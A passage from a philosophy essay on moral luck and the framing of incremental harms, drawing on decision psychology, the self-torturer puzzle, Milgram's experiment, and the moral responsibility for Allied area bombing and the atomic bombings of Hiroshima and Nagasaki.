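If premise 2 is true, and the officer and the emigrant differ only in their circumstances, they are equally to blame. We could treat them equally by excusing the officer, but the same reasoning would excuse anyone who gave in to a temptation that others never faced. Nagel warned that if we keep subtracting whatever a person doesn't control, the area in which we can judge him shrinks to "an extensionless point".

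The other way is to condemn the emigrant, as Zimmerman does. On his view, if the emigrant would freely have done the same things in the officer's place, he is as blameworthy as the officer, even though there is nothing he is responsible *for*.

Hanna thinks we should not accept this. He imagines Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids doing so. If we judge him by what he would do there, he is as culpable as someone who breaks the promise. One could count such facts only when a person can't control whether he faces the temptation, but then Jimmy would be less culpable whenever he could avoid the restaurant, which may depend on roadworks. In another of Hanna's cases, Jenny has grown up in an isolated utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist tyranny. She would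 collaborate under a regime like the Nazis', but it is very hard to believe that she is already as guilty as a collaborator.

Nagel's ordinary judgement seems better. Most citizens of Nazi Germany are culpable for failing a test that people elsewhere never had to take. If others would have failed it too, that should make us less self-righteous, but those citizens still failed it.

A programme already under way can still affect blame. Roger Crisp suggests that the harder the right choice is, the more praise someone deserves for making it and the less wrong it is to fail to make it. An officer whose colleagues and superiors all treat murder as routine may find it harder to refuse than the people who designed the camp did. But like the clerk who joined the ministry after a year, he has less excuse for not knowing what the camp is for. Whether arriving late makes him more or less blameworthy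 depends on the pressure he faced and how much he knew.

Robert Hartman argues that anyone who accepts that circumstantial luck affects blame should accept that luck in results does too. In his example, three people set out to commit murder. One sneezes before she can pull the trigger, the second fires but a bird intercepts the bullet, and the third kills her target. If circumstantial luck makes the one who sneezed less blameworthy than the one who missed, then by analogy the one who missed is less blameworthy than the one who killed. But it is doubtful that the one who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one who missed, since she had the same plan and was just as committed to it.

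Lewis also gives a reason to treat the two kinds of luck differently. If two people start out equally disposed to do wrong but only one is tempted, they end up different in character and conduct, whereas hitting or missing a target makes no such difference. *What Makes Circumstantial Luck Different and Why it Matters* likewise argues that we can accept some kinds of moral luck and reject others. On such a view, we can hold that the officer is more to blame than the emigrant without holding that Nils is more to blame than Petra.

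### Judging one case and comparing two

Philosophers tend to assume that most people blame the unlucky more. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, report that earlier experiments support this, but most of them showed each participant only the lucky or the unlucky version of a story. Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that the outcome strongly affected how much people blamed someone and wanted to punish him, but had only a marginal effect on whether they thought his act was wrong or permissible.

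Kneer and Machery used a story much like Nagel's bath. Each of two mothers, Anna and Beth, fills a bath, tells her two-year-old son to stand near it, and leaves the room for five minutes to answer the phone. Anna returns to find her son drowned, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each read about one of the mothers and rated on seven-point scales how wrong, blameworthy and impermissible her conduct was, and how much punishment she deserved. They judged Anna more harshly than Beth.

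In a second experiment, 95 people read both stories and rated both mothers. Across their experiments with this design, Kneer and Machery found that the vast majority of participants judged the lucky and unlucky agents equally blameworthy and their acts equally wrong. Judgements about punishment depended more on the outcome. In the few earlier studies that let people compare the two agents, about two thirds judged them alike.

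This seems to happen because people who learn of a death overestimate how likely it was beforehand. When they read that a child drowned, they think the danger must have been obvious and that the mother was more negligent for missing it. In Kneer and Machery's data, judgements about negligence accounted for the effect of the outcome on blame. Nobes et al. (2023) point out that most researchers in this area have concentrated on intention and outcome, which makes negligence easy to overlook. Participants who seemed to blame Anna for her bad luck may have been blaming her for carelessness they inferred from it.

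Kneer and Machery's results weaken the case for luck in results, since that case relies heavily on an intuition that most people seem to give up once they compare two stories side by side. But Kneer and Machery go too far in concluding that the puzzle doesn't arise because people don't have the conflicting intuitions that are supposed to create it. Seeing the stories together may encourage people to be consistent, and they may still react very differently to an actual mother whose child has drowned. A survey also can't establish who is really to blame.

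The outcome in these stories depends on a toddler, not on other contributors. The puzzle teams that Zultan and colleagues studied are more like the villagers, and people did blame a player more when her teammates' results had made her failure decisive. It would be useful to know whether they would still blame one player more when comparing two who had failed in exactly the same way.

If people overestimate in hindsight how predictable an outcome was, they may misjudge Nils and Petra in opposite ways. After the crash, it will seem that Nils should have known his lake was close to the limit, and that Petra could tell hers was already beyond saving. Neither of them knew this, but the mistake makes his act look worse and hers look better.

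## Judging one step or the whole series: how decisions are framed

When people read about only one of the two mothers, they blamed Anna more than Beth, but most of those who read both stories judged them alike. Our judgement can change with what we compare, even when the facts stay the same. Someone deciding whether to take the next step in a series can weigh that step alone or everything the series will do. The argument that the harm was already happening usually sounds more persuasive if he weighs the step alone.

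### Reference points

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that the way options are described can change which one people choose. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72 per cent of the students. Another 155 students read about the same programmes, described by how many people would die. They were told that 400 people would certainly die under the first programme, and 78 per cent chose the second.

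Tversky and Kahneman explain that people see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, a state they regard as neutral. In the first version that state is 600 deaths, so 200 survivors are a gain. In the second it is no deaths, so 400 deaths are a loss. People are also less sensitive to changes further from the reference point. The difference between winning $10 and $20 feels larger than the difference between winning $110 and $120, and the same is true of losses.

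So on this theory, if someone who adds to a harm counts from before it began, the hundredth victim will seem to add less than the first did. If he counts from the harm already done, the next victim will seem to add as much as the first did. Moving the reference point to the present can therefore make the next victim matter more, even though it is often a way of ignoring the past.

In another experiment, they asked people whether they would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator. When the calculator cost $15, 68 per cent said yes, but only 29 per cent did when it cost $125. The $5 buys the same things either way. A person who thinks one more death matters little because thousands have already died is making a similar mistake, unless the earlier deaths change how much harm this one does.

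### Narrow and broad framing

People can also go wrong by separating choices that belong together. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions and told them to look at both before choosing. In the first, 84 per cent chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent chose a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Here are the combined outcomes of the most popular pair of choices and of the pair that hardly anyone chose.

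| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance | Chose this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, risky loss | Win $240 | Lose $760 | 73% |
| Risky gain, sure loss | Win $250 | Lose $750 | 3% |

The second pair is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined figures to another 86 people, all of them chose it. Real money made little difference. In a version with much smaller stakes, where one in ten participants played for cash, 60 per cent still chose the worse pair.

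Narrow framing, which economists also call narrow bracketing, means judging each choice in a series on its own. In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people generally do better when they assess their choices together, because they take all the consequences into account. People often fail to do this even when they easily could. But Read and his co-authors also thought narrow framing is sometimes better.

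Most of the early experiments showed that people don't frame their choices broadly, but couldn't show that people frame them narrowly, because any set of choices would have been consistent with narrow framing. In *Revealing choice bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2024) designed three experiments that could test for narrow framing, covering risky investments, allocations between people, and shopping. Between 40 and 43 per cent of participants made choices consistent with narrow framing, and between 0 and 16 per cent made choices consistent with broad framing. After adjusting for how precise each model's predictions were, they found that narrow framing best described 74 per cent of participants and broad framing 13 per cent.

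In experiments like these, the researcher decides which choices count towards the total, but people who disagree about a harm often disagree about which choices to count. A company may want us to judge this year's emissions, while its critics want us to judge the last fifty years.

### A hundred steps

Suppose a series can run to a hundred steps. Each step produces a gain of 2 and an obvious harm of 1. It also does an extra 0.04 units of harm for every step already taken, perhaps because each one weakens something that the earlier ones have already weakened. The first step does no extra harm, the second does 0.04, and the hundredth does 3.96. After n steps, the balance of gain over harm is

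2n − n − 0.02n(n − 1)

| Steps taken | Total gain | Obvious harm | Extra harm | Balance so far | Balance of the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.8 | +8.2 | +0.64 |
| 26 | 52 | 26 | 13 | +13 | 0 |
| 51 | 102 | 51 | 51 | 0 | −1 |
| 75 | 150 | 75 | 111 | −36 | −1.96 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 198 | −98 | −2.96 |

Someone who weighs each step's gain against its obvious harm will approve all hundred steps, since a gain of 2 always exceeds a harm of 1. But comparing the end of the series with the beginning shows that it leaves everyone 98 units worse off. Judging each step separately reflects a habit that Tversky and Kahneman describe. They think people usually evaluate an act in a "minimal account", which includes only its direct consequences.

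The last column gives each step's marginal contribution, including the extra harm, and it is negative from the twenty-seventh step on. Someone who measured this correctly would stop in time, even when considering one step at a time. The narrow frame leads to the mistake because the extra harm depends on earlier steps, so a person who looks only at the present step will miss it.

These figures change if the other steps are certain to happen, as with the accelerating harm in the first section. Even the first step then worsens the final balance by 2.96, so someone who already knows he will take every step can't defend the first one by citing its +1 in the table.

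A newcomer who takes over after sixty steps inherits a balance of −10.8. He can't undo that, but he can decide whether to take the remaining forty steps, which would lower the balance by another 87.2. The relevant series for him is the part he can still affect.

Rejecting a series as a whole doesn't settle what to do once it is under way, so someone who counts past steps when deciding whether to continue can make a mistake. Suppose that the first step does 150 units of irreversible harm, and that each of the other ninety-nine produces a gain of 2, a harm of 1 and nothing else. The whole series ends at −51, so nobody should start it. But someone who arrives after the first step improves matters by 99 if he takes all the rest.

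Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If he counts from the start of the day, the bet looks like a chance to break even, and he is more likely to take it. They cite the observation that long shots are most popular in the last race. Counting from the start of the day is a broader frame than the minimal account, and it makes his decision worse.

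### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn described a series that is harder to deal with, because each step seems acceptable even to someone who has considered everything relevant. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn 1990), a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Moving up one setting increases the current through his body by too little for him to feel the difference. In the version in Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, he receives $100,000 each time he moves up. He can never move down again.

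At every setting he prefers to take the money, since the next setting feels the same and leaves him $100,000 richer. But at some point the pain becomes unbearable, and he would gladly give back everything he had earned, and pay more, to return to 0. His preferences are circular, since he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, yet also prefers 0 to 1,000.

This resembles the case of Parfit's torturers, except that the same man turns the dial and feels the pain. He can't say that someone else would have turned it, or that he never agreed to the other 999 turns. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position, and gave eating, smoking and idleness as examples. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes him on eating: "Just one more bite will give us pleasure and won't make us look fatter", although very many bites will make us look fatter.

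Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy reply that the man has misjudged the steps. They argue that if he tried the settings many times, his descriptions of the pain would differ slightly between some neighbouring settings, so he should expect slightly more pain at the higher one. Kagan argued similarly about the victim's reports, and both arguments face the same doubts about imperceptible pain.

At $100,000 each, a thousand moves bring in $100 million. If he would give up more than $100 million to escape the agony at the end, the average move did him more harm than the $100,000 could make up for. At least one move was therefore not worth the money, provided that the harm of the agony is the sum of the harms done by each move.

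Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that nobody with ordinary preferences would turn down any one of these offers if it came alone. They imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the self-torturer's pain at some setting where the self-torturer ought to have stopped. Researchers offer Barry $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't notice. It seems clear that Barry may take the money. Yet if one of the self-torturer's moves is a bad bargain, so is an injection that has the same effect on Barry. They think a good solution should require the self-torturer to stop before the end but allow him to accept any one of the offers if it came alone.

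### A fixed stopping point, or a project

Quinn's remedy was to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. The man might decide on 25, and should then stop there even though he would prefer 26. This is hard to justify, because if a person is rationally required to pursue what he prefers overall, it seems he should break the plan.

Michael Bratman based his answer on regret. He argued that if the man passes 25, there is little reason to think he will keep to any later resolution, so he should expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that a rational person knows that 1,000 is unacceptable, and so has good reason to expect that he will stop before it. Suppose he plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead. It is hard to see what he did wrong, since he is $100,000 richer and can't tell his pain apart from the pain he planned for.

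Tenenbaum and Raffman instead start from what they call vague projects. A person writing a book has to spend many hours on it, but no particular hour is essential. She will still finish if she reads one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon, but not if she always reads one more. So the project requires her to work often enough to finish. It permits her to work at a given moment even when she would rather read, but never requires her to.

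The self-torturer has two such projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain. He may refuse any of the offers for the sake of the second, but he must accept some of them to achieve the first. On this view, he can rationally stop anywhere that leaves him with an acceptable amount of both, and there is no exact point at which he must stop. Barry faces a single offer, which doesn't threaten his life as a whole, so he should take the money.

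The drawback of this solution is that it implies a pattern of acts can be irrational even though none of the acts in it is. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) rejects the premise that leads to this result. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so that less pain is always better, and that it would be odd for an author to aim only at a book that is vaguely good enough. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that the solution fails if the puzzle is only another version of the paradox of the heap, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman haven't shown that it is anything more. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the remedy based on plans and the one based on projects incomplete.

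Tenenbaum and Raffman are probably right that there is nothing special about setting 25. But their view does little to help a man who doubts he will stop in time, because it doesn't specify a move he must refuse. A fixed limit does, and it lets other people check whether he has kept to it. That may be a good reason to adopt one even if breaking it once would do no harm.

Their solution is also more attractive when the harm falls on the person who chooses. They apply it to smoking, assuming that each cigarette has the same small chance of causing cancer. Let g be the value of smoking one cigarette, p the chance that it causes cancer and D the badness of cancer. If one cigarette is worth the risk, g is greater than pD. The expected harm of n cigarettes is at most npD, which is less than their total value, ng, so they are worth the risk too. A smoker who goes by expected harm therefore can't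 approve of each cigarette but reject a lifetime of smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this too rigid, because it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

Perhaps it is, since the smoker is free to decide how much risk to accept in her own life. They say the same about a driver who sometimes speeds to avoid being late for a meeting, but that is less convincing. If each trip adds the same risk for pedestrians, the first few are as dangerous to them as the later ones. The driver can't excuse those first trips by saying that he is trying to be a fairly safe driver overall.

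### Is the frame a mistake?

In the disease problem, the same people live or die under both descriptions, so a person who made both majority choices must give up at least one. The hundred steps also involve only one set of facts, and anyone who approves all of them has failed to count some of the harm. Broad framing helps in these cases because it makes the mistake easier to see.

If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right about the self-torturer, a person can know all the facts and still be right to judge an act differently from the series it belongs to, so we would need to judge both. This seems to give the torturers an excuse. If a series can be bad without any act in it being wrong, each torturer can agree that the series is terrible and say that he only turned the switch by one step.

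That excuse plainly fails for the torturer in the old days, who turned one victim's switch a thousand times. He controlled the whole series, so he is responsible for it whatever we say about any single turn. In the new arrangement, nobody chooses all the turns, except perhaps the governor who set up the machines. Each torturer chooses only one press, and calling the series a policy doesn't change that. To condemn him for more than that press, we need one of the earlier arguments, about what his press adds or what he takes part in.

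A policy can be judged separately from the individual steps it covers when somebody can adopt it. The self-torturer can set a limit for himself, and a planning authority can set a rule for every mine it will consider. An official who approves one mine at a time can set such a rule too, and if he never considers doing so, he can't claim that he only had single mines to decide on. A driver can adopt a policy for his own trips but not for everyone's, and if he reasons as though he could, he is choosing between options he doesn't have.

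People also have some choice of frame. Tversky and Kahneman remark that the way someone frames an act can reflect whether he accepts or rejects responsibility for its consequences. If a manager asks his staff to report only this month's damage after a year of complaints about the total, he should have to defend that decision.

### Do large totals make people numb?

If people become less sensitive as a harm grows, later steps in a series should get less attention than they deserve. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, tested a version of this with programmes that save lives. They asked 54 students to act as officials of a small country choosing what to fund. Two of the programmes would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The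 students rated each water programme against a transport programme and an employment programme on a scale from −6 to +6, but never compared the two water programmes directly.

The average rating was 0.45 for the small camp and −0.20 for the large one, a small difference on a 13-point scale. When the researchers finally asked whether saving lives was better in one camp or the other, 44 per cent of students chose the smaller camp, 14 per cent chose the larger, and 42 per cent had no preference. Some students may have had a good reason to rate the small camp higher, such as a greater danger of reinfection in a large camp, though few mentioned one.

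In a second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They again rated the benefit higher when fewer people were at risk. In a third, when a disease threatened more people, participants said a treatment had to save many more lives to deserve a fixed amount of funding.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, later tried to repeat the first two studies. According to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an atlas of replications, three attempts to repeat the first study found the opposite effect, with people more sensitive to lives in the larger tragedy. The atlas records the overall result as mixed. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, still maintains that a life loses its value for people when it is one of many in danger, which is too confident as a general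 claim given those three opposite results.

The numbing may also depend on how the total is presented. Fetherstonhaugh and his co-authors describe research which found that the perceived size of a war's death toll grew roughly as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. At that rate, a toll ten times as large seems only about twice as large. When the researchers gave the same totals as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, so perceived size grew almost in proportion to the number of deaths. The narrower framing made people more sensitive in this case. A general who sees only the running total may therefore notice today's deaths less than one who sees a daily figure.

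*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reviews related findings that people become less willing to help the same number of victims as the total number in need rises, even when that total includes people nobody can help. The psychologists Daniel Västfjäll and Paul Slovic have linked this to a false sense of futility, in which thinking about the people we can't reach spoils the satisfaction of helping those we can. Someone who feels this about a famine may conclude that his gift is pointless, which is the size illusion that Glover described. But the feeling isn't evidence of how much good the gift does. Similarly, whether an act that caused a hundredth death was wrong depends on facts about the act and the victim, not on whether we feel numb to the death.

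### Gradual wrongdoing and the 15-volt switches

Gradual change may also hide misconduct. Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported in 2009 that people who checked others' estimates of the money in a jar were more likely to accept inflated figures if the inflation grew gradually than if it appeared suddenly. An inflated estimate is just as false either way, so the people who accepted it after a slow rise missed something that was there. Their failure to notice doesn't make the last increase any worse, or any better, than the same increase made in one jump. Harvard later concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies, so there is also reason for caution about this finding.

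The most famous graded series is in an experiment Stanley Milgram published in 1963. A man in a laboratory coat told 40 volunteers to give another man an electric shock each time the other man made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. The machine had thirty switches, rising in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 continued to 450.

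A natural explanation is that each volunteer had just given a shock only 15 volts weaker, so to refuse the next one he needed a reason that didn't also apply to the last. But Milgram didn't test whether volunteers would give a severe shock if asked for one at the start, so we can't tell from his results how much the small steps contributed.

Later work suggests that the size of the steps only partly explains why Milgram's volunteers continued. Dominic Packer reanalysed several of the experiments in 2008 and found that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out, though that step was no larger than the others. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that many volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter's scientific purpose and believed they were doing something worthwhile. If so, a volunteer who reached 300 volts may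 have known how far he had gone and thought the whole series was justified, in which case considering it as a whole would not have stopped him.

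## A historical test: from area bombing to the atomic bomb

Milgram planned his whole series of shocks in advance, and his volunteers could see from the first switch where it might end. The bombing of cities in the Second World War grew over about five years without such a plan, and thousands of people had a part in it.

At first, British crews aimed at specific targets, such as oil plants and railway yards, but they lost too many aircraft by day and often missed by miles at night. In December 1940 they attacked the centre of Mannheim in reprisal for German raids on British cities. In February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. This was area bombing, in which the target is the city itself. Arthur Harris, the commander most associated with the policy, took over Bomber Command about a week later. *Return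 from the Wilderness*, an assessment of his moral responsibility, concludes that his stubbornness and poor political sense made him a convenient scapegoat.

The raids on Hamburg in July 1943 started a firestorm. British and American bombers burned Dresden in February 1945. The Wilson Quarterly's *Sifting Dresden's Ashes* treats that raid as much like others of that winter, though people now tend to remember it as a unique horror. On the night of 9 to 10 March, more than 300 American B-29s flew low over Tokyo and dropped incendiaries on streets of wooden houses. By August, when the atomic bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the Americans had firebombed 67 Japanese cities.

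All the death tolls are uncertain. For the Japanese cities, *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives ranges, and the single figures in MercatorNet's *Among the dead cities* and The Spectator's *Any form of saturation bombing is a stain on humanity* (2025) fall within them. For Hamburg, *Fire From the Sky* (Schwarz, 2006) gives a higher figure than the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group. Older accounts of Dresden often gave 45,000 deaths or many more, but in 2010 a commission of historians set up by the city reached a much lower figure.

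| City | Date | Estimated deaths | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | July 1943 | 46,000; 40,000 | Schwarz; Future of Freedom Foundation |
| Dresden | February 1945 | Up to 25,000 | The city's commission |
| Tokyo | 9–10 March 1945 | 80,000 to over 100,000; 85,000 | Wellerstein; MercatorNet |
| Hiroshima | 6 August 1945 | 90,000 to 160,000; 118,661 civilians | Wellerstein; The Spectator |
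| Nagasaki | 9 August 1945 | 39,000 to 80,000 | Wellerstein |

### How each step made the next easier

In *Humanity* (1999), Glover, who devised the bandits example, asks how people who thought of themselves as decent came to bomb civilians. His account starts with the British naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which starved civilians. People who had accepted the blockade found it harder to object to bombing, which also killed civilians to weaken an enemy state. The bombing of Germany made it easier to burn Japanese cities, and the atomic bomb then looked like a more efficient way of doing something familiar.

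At each stage, people could defend the new practice by comparing it with the last one. Harris did this when he complained, in a remark that History News Network quotes, that people thought it all right for the navy to starve a city but "not nice" to bomb it. He had a point, but the comparison shows only that the two practices should be judged alike. Someone who thought that bombing cities was wrong could have asked whether the blockade had been wrong too. That is harder, because it means condemning something one's own country has already done.

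The steps also left behind aircraft, factories and staff. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American-led Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, wrote that the government became "increasingly committed to the ultimate use of the bomb" as it put more money and effort into the project. Like the gambler before the last race, the government was letting its past losses affect a choice about the future.

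Glover also describes how the work divided responsibility. The scientists thought they were only providing a weapon, and that society would be responsible for its use. The crews were obeying orders. The political machinery was so complicated that no single politician was clearly responsible. As a result, nobody involved thought of himself as causing what happened at Hiroshima.

Yet this division didn't make anyone's contribution small. The navigator in Kutz's discussion of Dresden could say that the city would have burned without him, but neither the atomic scientists as a group nor the officials who had to approve the atomic attack could say that it would have happened without them. They were more like two assassins whose bullets are both needed to kill. Each could point to someone else whose part was also necessary, but that doesn't show that their own part was unnecessary.

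### Bombing after the emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended the start of the British campaign but not most of what followed. He argued that a state may deliberately attack civilians in a "supreme emergency", when it faces imminent defeat by an enemy as terrible as Nazi Germany and has no other way to resist. He thought Britain was in that position in 1940. According to The Past's *War Classics*, he thought the killing could no longer be justified once Germany was in retreat and clearly going to lose. The emergency had passed long before the bombing reached its height, so it can't excuse most of the deaths.

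Dresden cannot be defended merely as the continuation of an accepted policy, because the case for bombing in 1940 depended on what would have happened without it. Walzer took that to be a serious risk of a Nazi victory. In February 1945 the alternative to burning Dresden was an Allied victory that might have come slightly later, so even if the raids were identical, what they were needed for had changed completely.

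Harris and others replied that bombing would shorten the war and so save lives overall. Walzer rejected this because it would allow a state to kill civilians whenever the expected benefits outweighed the deaths. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, objects that Walzer's own exception gives in to utilitarianism and contradicts the rest of his theory. The objection has some force, because if avoiding a Nazi victory is important enough to justify killing innocent people, it is hard to see why slightly smaller stakes never are. It is also unclear when the emergency ended, and a planner could always say that this month's raid was hardly less urgent than last month's. But wherever we draw that boundary, the bombing of Dresden came well after it, just as the man already in severe pain is well past the boundary in his case.

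The philosopher A. C. Grayling rejects even the earlier raids. According to America's *Terror Bombing* (2006), he argues that if it was immoral to bomb Hamburg when victory was uncertain, it was much more immoral to bomb Dresden, Hiroshima and Nagasaki when victory was close. Schwarz reports that Grayling also thinks the airmen should have refused to fly. On his view, someone who joins the programme late has less excuse than the people who began it, because he does as much harm with less reason.

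### Had the line already been crossed?

In *Hiroshima at 67*, Wellerstein (2012) argues that the atomic bombing was a continuation of the firebombing of Japanese cities. The Tokyo raid killed roughly as many people as the Hiroshima bomb. The firebombing had the same purpose of breaking Japan's ability and will to fight, and it also left survivors with terrible injuries. He argues that Hiroshima was the product of "a thousand small choices", and that the United States had already abandoned most of its moral limits before it dropped an atomic bomb.

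As a defence, the argument runs like this:

1. It was permissible to burn Tokyo.
2. Morally, dropping the atomic bomb was no different from burning Tokyo.
3. So it was permissible to drop the atomic bomb.

The case for continuity supports only premise 2. Wellerstein accepts something close to that premise but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks "We were already burning civilians" is no better a defence than a suspect's plea that he had been committing war crimes for months. He later added that continuity makes the moral question larger, because we have to ask whether it was right to make massacre a standard method of war rather than whether two massacres were justified.

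Premise 2 is also doubtful, as Wellerstein's own figures show. The proportions below are the share of people at risk who were killed in each attack.

| Attack | Population | Proportion killed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, targeted areas only | 1.5 million | No more than 7% |
| Hiroshima | 345,000 | 26–46% |
| Nagasaki | 260,000 | 15–30% |

The totals look similar because Tokyo was so much bigger. Wellerstein estimates that the Hiroshima bomb would have killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people if the Americans had dropped it near the centre of the Tokyo raid, and more in a denser district one kilometre away. The Tokyo raid was also unusually deadly for a fire raid. Later ones killed far fewer people on average, partly because the cities were less crowded and residents could hear hundreds of bombers coming and run.

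So even if the firebombing would otherwise have continued, the atomic bomb added a very large number of deaths. If an ordinary fire raid on Hiroshima would have killed 5,000 people, then on the lowest estimate the bomb killed 85,000 more. Anyone who says it made little difference is comparing it with the deadliest raid on Tokyo instead of with what would otherwise have happened to Hiroshima.

The harm was not already under way in Hiroshima, either. In his memoir, which the blog Isegoria excerpted at length in 2025, Groves writes that he wanted targets that air raids had not yet damaged, so that his staff could measure the bomb's effects. The burning of other cities could not justify the bombing to the people who lived in these undamaged ones.

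The bomb also did new kinds of damage. Radiation sickness killed some survivors of the blast within weeks, and radiation exposure raised the risk of cancer for others. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* reports Grayling's observation that survivors felt an added dread for themselves and later generations. But the people who ordered the attack understood little about radiation. The radiation made what they did more harmful, though it is less clear that it makes them more to blame.

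Precedent is harder to assess. The physicist Niels Bohr was already worried about a nuclear arms race in 1944, and using the bomb might have made it seem an ordinary weapon. Some of those involved hoped instead that the horror of its first use would stop anyone from using it again. No country has used one in war since, though we can't infer from that how large the risk was at the time.

A new weapon at least gave people an occasion to think again. In June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb before using it on a city. CERN Courier notes that Arthur Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who were advising the government, recommended immediate military use instead. It would have been much harder to propose an alternative to the next routine fire raid.

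Defenders of the bomb often add that it ended the war and so saved lives. This may be true, although the Soviet Union declared war on Japan between the two atomic attacks, and historians can't fully separate the effect of that declaration from the effect of the bombs. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bomb was nothing new, because the bomb could end the war only if it did something to Japan's leaders that burning 67 cities had not.

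### What Truman decided

President Harry Truman took office in April 1945, when the programme was nearly complete. Groves, the general who made the plans, later described Truman's decision in his memoir as "one of noninterference—basically, a decision not to upset the existing plans". Yet he still regarded the decision as Truman's. In the same memoir he praises Truman's resolve as an act of unsurpassed courage and wisdom, and in *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963) he says that he had no power to decide because the matter was the president's.

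The US Army's history of the decision states that Truman decided to use the bomb and that there was never any doubt of it. Wellerstein (2020) thinks Groves was closer to the truth. In Wellerstein's account, Truman never weighed the bomb against an invasion, and Groves, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and others later developed the story that he had, in answer to critics. Nearly everyone senior in the project assumed that the United States would use the bomb once it had one. Truman took part in two important choices. He backed Stimson's refusal to bomb Kyoto, and on 10 August he halted the atomic attacks because he couldn't face wiping out another 100,000 people, including "all those kids".

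Wellerstein's book *The Most Awful Responsibility*, published in December 2025, goes further. According to his summary in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, the president probably believed that Hiroshima was a military base. Stimson had contrasted it with Kyoto so sharply that Truman thought he was choosing between a base and a city. He learned otherwise on 8 August. By then the attack on Nagasaki was under way, and he had been given no warning of it.

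Thomas (2026), in *Q&A*, asked Wellerstein what had persuaded him. Wellerstein cited Truman's journal from July 1945, which records an agreement that "soldiers and sailors are the target and not women and children". Other historians have suspected Truman of misleading himself or posterity, but Wellerstein finds it simpler to suppose that Truman recorded the agreement as he understood it. Wellerstein has also found no evidence from the time that Truman saw the final order to attack. He calls his account an interpretation, and gaps in the records don't rule out that someone told Truman more.

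Even if Wellerstein is right, "noninterference" is a weak defence. Sartorio's two employees could each say that pressing a button alone would have saved nobody. But Truman could have stopped the attack by himself, as he showed on 10 August, and since the plan would go ahead unless he objected, his choice was decisive. The plans could also change. Groves repeatedly argued for Kyoto as a target because it was big enough to reveal the full extent of the damage, but Stimson kept refusing, and about a million people were safer as a result.

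Truman's mistaken belief, if he held it, gives him a better excuse. But he was approving the use of the most powerful weapon ever made, and he could easily have asked how many people lived in Hiroshima. His excuse is stronger for Nagasaki, because he apparently didn't know that a second bomb was about to be dropped.

Truman's order of 10 August also bears on the dispute about continuity, because it stopped the atomic bombing while the conventional bombing continued and even increased. In 1948 he told his military leaders that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. He seems to have regarded using it as a separate step, though this did not help the people still being bombed with incendiaries.

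### Anscombe's vote

In 1956 Oxford proposed to give Truman an honorary degree. Berkman (2026), in *How Elizabeth Anscombe’s protest changed the course of moral philosophy*, tells how Anscombe, then an obscure philosopher, opposed the degree before the assembled university on 1 May. She argued that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is murder, and that this had plainly happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

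On this view, what matters is that the bombers meant to kill these people, not how many they had already killed or whether another weapon would have killed as many. Crooked Timber's *Kamm versus Anscombe* (2007) defends Anscombe against a critic who cited the sinking of a Norwegian ferry that carried passengers as well as heavy water for the German bomb project. The saboteurs wanted to destroy the cargo, and the passengers' deaths didn't help them do it. At Hiroshima, the deaths were supposed to persuade Japan's leaders to surrender.

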